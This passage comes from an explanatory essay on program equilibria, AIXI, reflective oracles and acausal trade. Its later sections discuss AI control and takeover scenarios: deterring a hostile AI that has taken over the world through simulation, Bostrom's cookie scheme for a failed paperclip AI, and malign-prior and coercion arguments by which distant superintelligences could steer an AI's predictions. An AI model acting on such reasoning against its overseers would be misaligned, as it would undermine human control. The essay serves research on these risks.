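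One general proof therefore covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, which take up far fewer than k characters, so for large k the resulting proof fits within the limit and both programs find it. Critch extends the theorem to programs of different designs, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The length allowed for this proof grows with the length of the opponent's code.

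PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. Its second check requires a proof that the opponent's search fails, and that proof may be longer than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect against itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. So AntiBot defects, but no proof that it does fits within k characters.

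The general question is how long a proof in PA must be to show that no contradiction has a proof of up to n characters. Logicians know that its length must be at least n raised to some positive power, but they don't know whether about n characters would be enough. Several of the matches that Duclaux and colleagues study depend on the answer. They checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, but readers don't have to trust those agents, because Lean checks every step.

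### Payor's lemma

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) describes another route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The lemma is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

Critch reads □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy: if it provably cooperates, it does cooperate. In these terms, a group that cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy will cooperate. The proof has six steps:

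1. T proves x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So T proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, T proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □x → x.
5. Since T proves this, it also proves □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves x.

Unlike Löb's proof, this one needs no sentence that refers to itself, and it uses only the first two of the three facts about provability. But it requires a different kind of program from FairBot, whose code guarantees only □x → x, which is weaker than the lemma's assumption. To use the lemma, each program has to cooperate once it finds a proof of □x → x, without waiting for a proof of x. This is still safe because, by Löb's theorem, if □x → x is provable, so is x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to show that three such programs cooperate, and estimates that this approach is about three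 times more efficient than using Löb's theorem.

The lemma is attractive mainly because it might work with probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in any logic that has those first two facts, whereas Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. A probabilistic version could let programs cooperate when they are confident about each other but have no proof. But the post's author has since qualified its argument, and LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* entry, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

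### Simulating the opponent

A program may be unable to prove what its opponent will do if the opponent is a large neural network, whose code reveals little about its behavior, but it may still be able to run the opponent. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move.

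When two of them meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. If ε is 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates and the earlier ones copy it, so both programs cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is at most one half, this is no more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

With three players, each run may need to simulate two opponents, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program draw a random time step. If it draws the first step, it acts without simulating anyone. If it draws a later step, it simulates all the programs at earlier steps and responds to what they did, as if in a repeated game.

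How well this works depends on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any set of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates to show what can go wrong without a shared source. If all three cooperate, they get 10 gold pieces each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two of them can hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

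Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability ¾, and makes the same move throughout any one set of simulations. Each of the other two independently sees him defect with probability ¾, and hires a lawyer if so. There is a 9/16 chance that both hire one, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he doesn't, which averages 13. His expected share is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is better than cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, he still expects about 10.66. The punishers have the same aim, but they can't make sure they act together.

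### Do different designs work together?

FairBots, PrudentBots and simulators mostly cooperate with one another, so a world containing all of them need not split into cliques. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a fourth program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. With one adjustment to PrudentBot, any two of these programs cooperate. CliqueBot, as expected, cooperates with none of them.

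For example, a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot would make FairBot cooperate. The program would then cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. PrudentBot would reject the program if it required its opponent to always defect against DefectBot, because the program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore has to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε.

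This is encouraging, but researchers designed all four programs to cooperate in this one game. A 2013 tournament tested a more varied set, because contestants could submit whatever programs they liked. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

### When the code is hidden or the bargain is unclear

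Barasz and colleagues call their setup artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. They claim that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when each program receives only a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of its opponent's code. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. Then the pure program equilibria, in which nobody chooses a program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing may not help, because if the opponent sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, the program's owner can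 change what it does on all the others.

They also simulated populations choosing among eight programs, including FairBot with a limit on proof length. More successful programs became more common. When programs could read each other's code in full, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation. With partial information, cooperation generally increased the more programs knew about their opponents, with some exceptions when they knew very little. These results depend on which eight programs were available, although three other sets gave similar results when programs could read each other's full code.

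Other games raise further difficulties, such as matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that this game has no Nash equilibrium if the players submit modal agents, even if they can choose among them at random.

A game can also have too many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60 per cent of the time, so Row averages 1.2 and Column 2.4. Suitable programs can make either this deal or 2 each an equilibrium. If Row's program is written to cooperate only on the equal deal and Column's only on the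 unequal one, both defect and get 1 each, even though each can read the other's code.

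## Can a lone agent treat other agents as part of its environment?

FairBot and PrudentBot treat an opponent as a special kind of object, reading its code and trying to prove theorems about its moves. The designer of a lone AI might object that other agents don't need special treatment. On this view, a rival, a copy or a programmer is a physical thing that affects what the AI observes, just as the weather does. An AI that learns to predict its surroundings will therefore learn to predict other agents too, and a good single-agent theory already covers them.

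The formal part of this objection is correct. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes several agents that act at the same time and then each receive an observation and a reward. If the policies of all but one agent are fixed, those policies and the rules of the game together form an ordinary environment for the remaining agent. This environment is a function that takes the agent's history and next action and returns probabilities for what it will observe. The function does not mark the other agents as players. But the agent can learn to predict this environment only if the environment is among the possibilities it considers.

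### AIXI and its hypotheses

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known ideal agent of this kind in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent, now called AIXI, doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with what has happened. It predicts with a weighted average of the rest:

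ξ(e | h, a) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the next action, and e is the observation and reward that follow. Each ν is a possible environment, and w(ν | h) is its current weight. AIXI uses ξ to look ahead and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

The list of environments includes the weather, a chess program, and any person whose brain a computer could simulate, but not AIXI itself. If some program P could learn to predict every program that outputs a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone could write a program that runs P at each step and outputs the opposite of P's prediction. P would always be wrong about that program, so no program can learn to predict all programs. AIXI can do so only because it is not a program, which is also why it is not on the list.

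Hutter acknowledged from the start that AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that it is not even *limit computable*. A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep revising an estimate that eventually gets as close as you like to the right value, even if nobody can tell when it is that close. A version of AIXI that is allowed to fall slightly short of the best possible reward is limit computable, but still not computable.

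AIXI therefore gives no weight to a world that contains AIXI itself or an equally powerful agent. It might find a program that behaves like such an agent for a while, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines such failures in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

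### A grain of truth

Game theorists had met the same difficulty outside AI research. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely, know its rules, see each other's moves, and maximize expected utility given their beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

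This condition is hard to satisfy because what each player does depends on what she believes about the others. It holds in one case where two people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate through some round and then defect for ever, or start defecting for ever sooner if her opponent defects. Suppose Row is sure that Column will cooperate through round 10. With the payoffs used earlier, Row does best to cooperate through round 9 and then defect. She gets 3 instead of 2 in round 10, and 1 per round afterwards either way. Defecting in round 9 would give her 3 and then 1, which is worse than 2 and then 3 unless she cares much less about later rounds. Her best strategy is therefore the same kind she expects from Column, so Column can anticipate it.

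This fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. As Leike and colleagues point out, the best response may then be a strategy that neither player has considered. Adding that strategy to the list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore her best response, which may also be missing. The list has to contain every best response to beliefs about the strategies on it. A list of all possible strategies would meet this requirement, but there are too many strategies for each to have a positive probability.

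### Two players who cannot both be right

Deterministic players face another obstacle even if they know everything about each other. In matching pennies, say player 1 wins if the choices match. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's code.

1. If player 1 is going to choose heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 chooses tails.
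2. If player 1 predicts that in turn, it also chooses tails, so it was not going to choose heads.
3. The same argument rules out tails.

In matching pennies, a correct prediction gives one player a reason to do something else, so at least one player must predict wrongly or fail to act on its prediction. Two FairBots avoid this problem because predicting cooperation leads each to cooperate, which makes the prediction true.

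Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a stronger computer wouldn't help. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not work out. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with a halting oracle could predict an ordinary program, but could not always predict another player who also had one.

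### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. It asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle has to follow three rules:

- if the probability is above p, it answers yes
- if the probability is below p, it answers no
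- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random

The third rule removes the contradiction. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with a probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because M would do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the third rule allows a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for every such program at once.

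An agent can use this oracle to maximize expected utility. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's designer writes a second program, E, that outputs 1 with this probability:

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

To compare its actions, the agent uses a program, E, that runs a model of the world with each action in place of the agent's own choice. E outputs 1 with a probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The model can include other agents that use the same oracle. None of the programs gets stuck simulating the others, because each agent makes its choice with a single question to the oracle.

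In matching pennies, heads is action 1, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1 chooses heads with probability x, and player 2 does so with probability y.

1. Player 1 expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails. Its program E therefore outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.
2. Player 2 expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.
3. If y were above ½, player 1 would always choose heads. Then 1 − x would be 0 and player 2 would always choose tails, so y would be 0, a contradiction.
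4. If y were below ½, player 1 would always choose tails and player 2 would always choose heads, another contradiction. So y = ½.
5. If x were above ½, player 2 would always choose tails, and if x were below ½, it would always choose heads. Neither fits y = ½, so x = ½ too.

Each player predicts the other correctly, since the correct prediction is a probability of ½. This is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

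The result holds for any game where each player chooses once from a finite list of actions. If one action is strictly better for an agent, the oracle's answer must lead the agent to take it, so the agent randomizes only between equally good actions. When every agent meets this condition, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

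These agents follow CDT because E changes only the agent's own action, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy. Defecting is better by 1 point out of a maximum of 3. When action 1 is to defect, E outputs 1 with probability (⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅔, so the oracle has to answer yes.

If there are several equilibria, the oracle also determines which one the agents play. Suppose the two friends at the station each ask the oracle whether the other is likely to be at the north entrance. One reflective oracle sends both north, and another sends both south. Under a third, each goes north half the time, so they often miss each other. The agents can predict each other because they share an oracle, but a designer can't tell from the theory which oracle they will share.

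### Agents that have to learn

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents begin with a model of the world that includes the other players' programs. Leike and colleagues combined the oracle with an agent like AIXI, which has to learn what its environment is. The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. Its weighted average over these environments is itself one of them, and a program with the same oracle can also carry out the best policy for that average. The agent therefore gives some weight to worlds that contain others like it. This provides the grain of truth for a class that includes all computable policies, whereas the classes in earlier examples were very small.

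They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their procedure builds a table of approximate answers to the first k questions and runs the programs in those questions for k steps to look for contradictions. It then extends the table, going back to try different answers when it gets stuck. Each answer eventually stops changing, but the procedure doesn't indicate when.

Even with a grain of truth, an agent that maximizes expected reward may never learn to play well if it doesn't know the game. In Leike and colleagues' example, player 1 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins two-thirds of the time. Either player could win every round by changing its pattern while the other kept the same one, player 1 to always heads or player 2 to tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because each began by thinking it very likely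 that any departure from its pattern would mean getting nothing ever again, and neither tries the departure that would show this to be false.

Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know they are playing one.

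In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where players know the game and simply maximize expected utility, and they supplied the proof. They also removed the earlier paper's requirement that players know the others reason as they do.

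Several older theorems had seemed to rule out such a result. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered adding a tiny random amount to each payoff. Two actions would then almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs, so players would not choose at random, and in matching pennies they could not keep predicting each other and acting on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games excludes arbitrary changes of this kind. The oracle can also set probabilities for programs that never finish, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but it relies on the oracle to produce exact ties that there is no reason to expect in real machines.

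### Predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in AI agents built on models that already predict both actions and observations.

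The agent can then treat what it learns about itself as evidence about others. A universe in which two agents run the same program takes less code to describe than one in which they run different programs. Since shorter descriptions get more weight, the agent starts out expecting some similarity between itself and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues have it choose by EDT, so it cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect. Against other opponents, its choice under EDT depends on how likely the two choices are to match. The agent gets that probability from its model of the universe, so nobody has to set it by hand.

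They also introduce a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about a single predictor, which is a weighted average over all programs that can consult the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not have to assign outputs to programs that never finish. But every agent that uses it must start with the same prior, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

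Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Those beliefs can still be wrong about the results of actions the agent never takes, as they were for the players who kept to their patterns in matching pennies.

### What is left of the objection

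An agent can treat other agents as part of its environment if they are much weaker than it is. AIXI, for example, can predict a person without game theory if a computer could simulate that person's brain. This approach fails for agents of equal ability, because the set of environments an agent considers may exclude every world containing an agent like itself, even if the set is adequate for everything else.

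Even a lone AI has to model at least one agent as powerful as itself, because to plan for next year it must predict what it will do next year. Wyeth and colleagues apply their results to Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses each action by predicting its own later behaviour instead of planning it all in advance. Earlier work on Self-AIXI had assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible for itself. Reflective oracles provide a set of policies for which this is true, so an agent can use them to model itself as well as a rival of equal power.

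Reflective oracles may suit self-prediction better than games between separate agents. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players in a game use the same oracle. Two AIs built by different teams, for example, would have no obvious way to arrive at the same one. Wyeth and colleagues think it more sensible for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the parts of a single mind might share one.

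These results depend on an oracle that nobody can build. A limit-computable oracle can be approximated, but an AI with a deadline cannot tell whether the approximation is good enough yet. The oracle also gives an agent the probabilities of its successor's choices without the agent having to calculate them, so it bypasses the problem of trusting a successor the agent cannot predict. The theorems show that agents of equal power can treat one another as part of the environment without contradiction, but not how an agent with limited time could learn to do so.

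## How did distant superintelligences enter the design of a lone AI?

The agents in the reflective-oracle theorems play a game together and learn about each other from what they observe. A singleton would have no comparable agents to observe, but it could still conclude that equally powerful minds exist beyond the reach of any signal. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives several reasons to expect this. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the rapid early expansion of space, predict a vast number of other universes. The AI might also be running inside a computer simulation, which somebody must have built.

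Distant superintelligences could affect a lone AI's decisions in three ways. The AI could trade with them. They could reward or punish copies of it in simulations. And the mere possibility that they are interfering could change what the AI believes about its surroundings.

### Trade without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but act on their models of each other. Suppose one AI wants forests, and another, in a galaxy the first will never see, wants cathedrals. Each has 100 units of material, and each values its favourite thing at the square root of the amount in its own galaxy plus the square root of the amount in the other galaxy. If the forest AI grows only forests and the cathedral AI builds only cathedrals, each gets √100 + √0 = 10. If both split their material equally between forests and cathedrals, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

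They could arrive at the split as follows:

1. The forest AI considers which other agents probably exist, and concludes that some of them want cathedrals and think about agents like itself.
2. It works out how such an agent makes decisions, and finds that the agent will grow forests only if it expects cathedrals in return.
3. The cathedral AI does the same from its side, so what it expects depends on how the forest AI really decides.
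4. Each AI therefore gives half its material to the other's goal. Neither ever sees what it received.

Either AI could do better by keeping everything while the other splits:

| | Cathedral AI splits | Cathedral AI keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Forest AI splits** | 14.1, 14.1 | 7.1, 17.1 |
| **Forest AI keeps everything** | 17.1, 7.1 | 10, 10 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) keeps everything. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), splitting is better if the probability that the other AI makes the same choice is above about 0.71. Under functional decision theory (FDT), splitting is better if the other AI's choice depends closely enough on the output of the agent's own decision procedure.

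The gain from trade also depends on what the AIs want. If each valued only the total amount of its favourite thing, it would get 100 from keeping everything and 50 + 50 from the split, so it would have no reason to trade. An AI that cared only about forests on Earth would gain nothing from trading with an AI in another galaxy.

The modelling in step 2 is very demanding, because a distant partner that wants to trade with a particular civilisation's AI has to tell it apart from all the similar AIs that might have existed instead, and then predict its decision. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) avoids much of this modelling. It starts from what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls superrationality, which means cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. In a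 large enough universe, many agents will reason in much the same way about whether to cooperate. If one of them takes the others' values into account, that is evidence that they are taking its values into account as well.

In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that agent X can have reason to help agent Y even if Y could never help X, because X's decision makes it more likely that other agents, in the same position toward X as X is toward Y, will decide to help X. No agent has to identify a trading partner or check that it delivered.

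X still has to estimate what distant agents want without being able to observe them. It also has to judge how similar their reasoning is to its own, a question FDT left open for programs that are not identical. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025 but says it is not currently one of the institute's research priorities.

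### Selling influence over a failed AI

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes using acausal trade as a safety measure. Suppose programmers try to give an AI the goal of the 2004 plan but end up with one that wants to make paperclips. The paper suggests adding a second goal that the AI cannot achieve by itself but that alien superintelligences could achieve using few resources. The AI might, for example, want each of them to create a particular small data file, which Bostrom calls a cookie. It would then have a reason to give the aliens some influence over its behaviour in return for cookies, and some of them might use that influence to help people.

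Leaving out a tiny extra term, the AI's utility is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures paperclips (and is not negative), U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Bostrom takes γ = 0.1 and an AI that controls 100 billion galaxies. If nobody would otherwise make cookies, persuading 1 per cent of the aliens to do so multiplies the AI's utility by 1.001. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, or 100 million. (Bostrom says a billion, ten times what his formula gives.) He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of this surplus, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. People would still get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 on Bostrom's figures.

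The cookie has to be easy for people to program and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a human-level civilisation to discover. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different small files.

In Bostrom's example of a recipe that fails, the cookie is a file containing the human genome, chosen in the hope that only AIs from humanlike civilisations could produce it. In a small universe, nobody else has human DNA, so nobody can make the file. In a universe large enough for human DNA to have evolved repeatedly, nearly every other plausible genome has evolved too, and some AI probably wants each of them. An alien could then make almost any genome file and expect some AI to want it, so the recipe would no longer select humanlike partners.

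Too many traders can also eliminate the gains from trade. If a huge number of aliens make cookies, each one's share of influence falls until it is worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie. Bostrom proposes limiting the offer to the nearest N alien AIs. If many AIs want cookies, the aliens may make every kind anyway, and each AI can enjoy its cookies without giving anything in return. He suggests that an AI count only the cookies that the aliens made specifically to trade with it. But that requires the AI to work out what the aliens would have done if it had wanted something else, and no one knows how to program that.

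The aliens could also copy themselves to increase their share of the influence, unless the AI counts only those that arose independently. An AI that failed to learn human values would therefore need a precise definition of an independent alien superintelligence. Bostrom offers no code for this definition or for a definition of what is good for people, though the first may be easier to write.

### Deterrence by simulation

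In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a way for people to influence a hostile AI that they could not defeat. If people build a friendly AI, they could later simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead, and reward each simulated AI only if it spares humanity. A hostile AI that has just taken over the world might then wonder whether its world is one of these simulations.

The AI may give up very little by acting on this doubt. Suppose that sparing the Earth means losing a billionth of everything it could otherwise achieve. It thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it is in a simulation, and that the simulators would reward it for sparing the Earth with a ten-thousandth of that total. Its expected gain is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one ten-millionth, which is a hundred times the loss.

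Nelson's blog cites *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), in which the philosopher Adam Elga describes a villain who learns that somebody has made an exact copy of his base with a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate will suffer unless he surrenders. Elga argues that the villain should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate. In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko applied similar reasoning to people, suggesting that a future AI might punish those who had foreseen it but not helped to create it.

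Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) treats deterrence as a possible last line of defence, without claiming that it is reliable, and lists features that would make an AI "deterrence-proof". For instance, the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations at all, or bind itself in advance to ignore any such offer.

The simulation has to resemble the real situation closely enough that the AI can't tell them apart, and the reward has to be something it wants. A commenter on *Rolf Nelson how to deter a rogue AI* considers an AI whose goal is to complete a long calculation. It might count a calculation done inside a simulation, but the commenter thinks this only emphasises how far the simulated AI is from the real one. An AI that wanted paperclips in the outside world would have even less reason to value simulated ones.

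Offers can also cancel each other out. For every civilisation that rewards an AI for sparing its creators, there might be another that rewards it for destroying them. If the AI considers both equally likely and the rewards are equal, it has no reason to change its behaviour. Nelson's proposal therefore needs the AI to expect more simulators that reward sparing its creators than simulators that reward destroying them. Humanity might make the difference if the AI knows that its own creators intended to run such simulations, but an AI that considers the whole universe has far more simulators to take into account.

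### Programs that contain other civilisations

Simulators might influence an AI even if it doesn't care about their rewards, because its method of prediction could lead it to believe that the simulators exist. Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*. The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, is the set of weights that AIXI initially gives to programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

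Suppose an AI uses this prior to predict what a camera will record next. One program that fits the past recordings simulates the true laws of physics, finds the camera and outputs its recordings. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that someone might use such a program to make predictions. They produce a copy of the camera's recordings in a place where the program will read it. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* calls the AI's universe Predictoria and the other one Adversaria.

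The table compares the two programs, using invented lengths:

| Part of the program | Predictoria: true physics | Adversaria: inhabitants copy the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits | 150 bits |
| Whether the inhabitants decide to interfere | none | 7 bits |
| Which recordings they copy | none | 113 bits |
| **Total** | **800 bits** | **770 bits** |

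The Adversaria program is 30 bits shorter than the true physics program, so it starts with 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) times the weight. The camera's past recordings don't change this ratio, because both programs reproduce them exactly. When the AI faces an important decision, Adversaria's inhabitants can output a false prediction that leads the AI to act as they wish. The argument depends on whether Adversaria's output is easier to specify, because if the true physics program were 30 bits shorter, it would have the billion-to-one advantage instead.

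Christiano restated his case in comments on a critic's post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argued that a camera on Earth is an arbitrary object, and a program needs a lot of extra code to find it and read its data. If our physics worked like the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, a hard drive would be a complicated moving pattern of cells, and no simple rule would extract its contents. The inhabitants of Adversaria, however, could put their message where a simple rule is likely to pick it up. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives examples of such rules, including reading one cell at regular intervals and checking whether the total number of cells is odd or even.

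Interference need not add many bits to the program either. If the inhabitants interfere with only 1 per cent probability, the program needs about 7 extra bits to specify the case in which they do. They can also save bits by copying only recordings that someone is using for important decisions, whereas the true-physics program has to pick out one camera from everything in the universe.

The critic replies that the inhabitants cannot know where the program reads its output. In his example, the machine running their universe has 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings. Nothing they observe reveals the settings, because output doesn't affect anything inside their universe. There are 3<sup>80</sup> possible combinations, so specifying the right one takes about 127 bits, and being more intelligent wouldn't improve the odds of guessing it. On this view, sensible inhabitants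 wouldn't try.

Christiano accepts that the distant superintelligences have to guess but thinks they can cover many possibilities at once. They could run experiments at energies never seen before, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, and build a quadrillion cameras. They can ignore rules that nobody could influence. The camera on Earth appears earlier in history and in a less crowded universe, but Christiano considers these advantages small. The need to guess therefore doesn't settle the question, and neither side has calculated the actual lengths.

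The true-physics program might also use the inhabitants' shortcut and specify "a data stream that someone is using to make valuable predictions" instead of the camera's position. Defenders of Christiano's argument doubt that this is simpler than the rules Adversaria could exploit, such as reading from the most energetic event in the universe.

Another objection is that the inhabitants may lack the computing power to work out what the AI will observe and decide, since the AI uses a prediction method powerful enough to simulate them. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses whether doing so requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different efficiency.

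Nobody can compute the universal prior, so the argument does not apply directly to any AI that people could build. An approximation might leave out programs that take as long to run as a simulation of a whole civilisation. *Changing my mind* gives the argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* does not use the universal prior. In its example, people ask an AI adviser, called an Oracle, whether to go to war with aliens. The Oracle suspects that it may be in a simulation, and that the simulators choose what it will see after it gives its advice. It also believes that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than human ones, so simulators are more likely to favour the aliens. This shifts the Oracle's predictions in the aliens' favour. The argument needs no assumption about program lengths, but it requires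 the Oracle to have a justified opinion about the values of civilisations it has never observed.

### Changing where the AI thinks it is

Yudkowsky applied the worry to a particular type of design in 2016, on a website for technical explanations called Arbital. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers really want. It has to infer from its inputs who they are. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how a distant superintelligence could exploit this inference by running many simulated copies of the AI. The AI would then conclude that it is probably one of the copies and that its programmers are probably whatever the superintelligence has chosen to put in the simulation.

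If the AI expects a million indistinguishable copies and gives each the same weight as the original, it assigns a probability of only one in 1,000,001 to being the original. Yudkowsky expects the attack to work if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations, and considers being in a simulation as one possible cause.
- The AI thinks distant superintelligences probably use a logical decision theory (FDT, UDT or a relative) and care about what happens in its region.
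- The AI's goal depends on its beliefs about its environment, so that changing those beliefs changes its behaviour.

The AI does the damage itself by modelling the superintelligence and acting on the result, without the superintelligence sending anything. The superintelligence would rather not run the copies, provided the AI expected them anyway. But running them would take few resources compared with what it would gain from controlling everything in the AI's future reach, so Yudkowsky thinks it would run them if the AI could tell whether it had.

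Christiano thinks an AI has failed at learning if it is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation and makes thousands of bad predictions as a result. After a hundred wrong predictions, it should notice that it isn't in a simulation, or at least that assuming it is doesn't help. He also rejects giving every copy equal weight. He points out that AIXI gives some weight to simple predictors that never accept the simulation argument.

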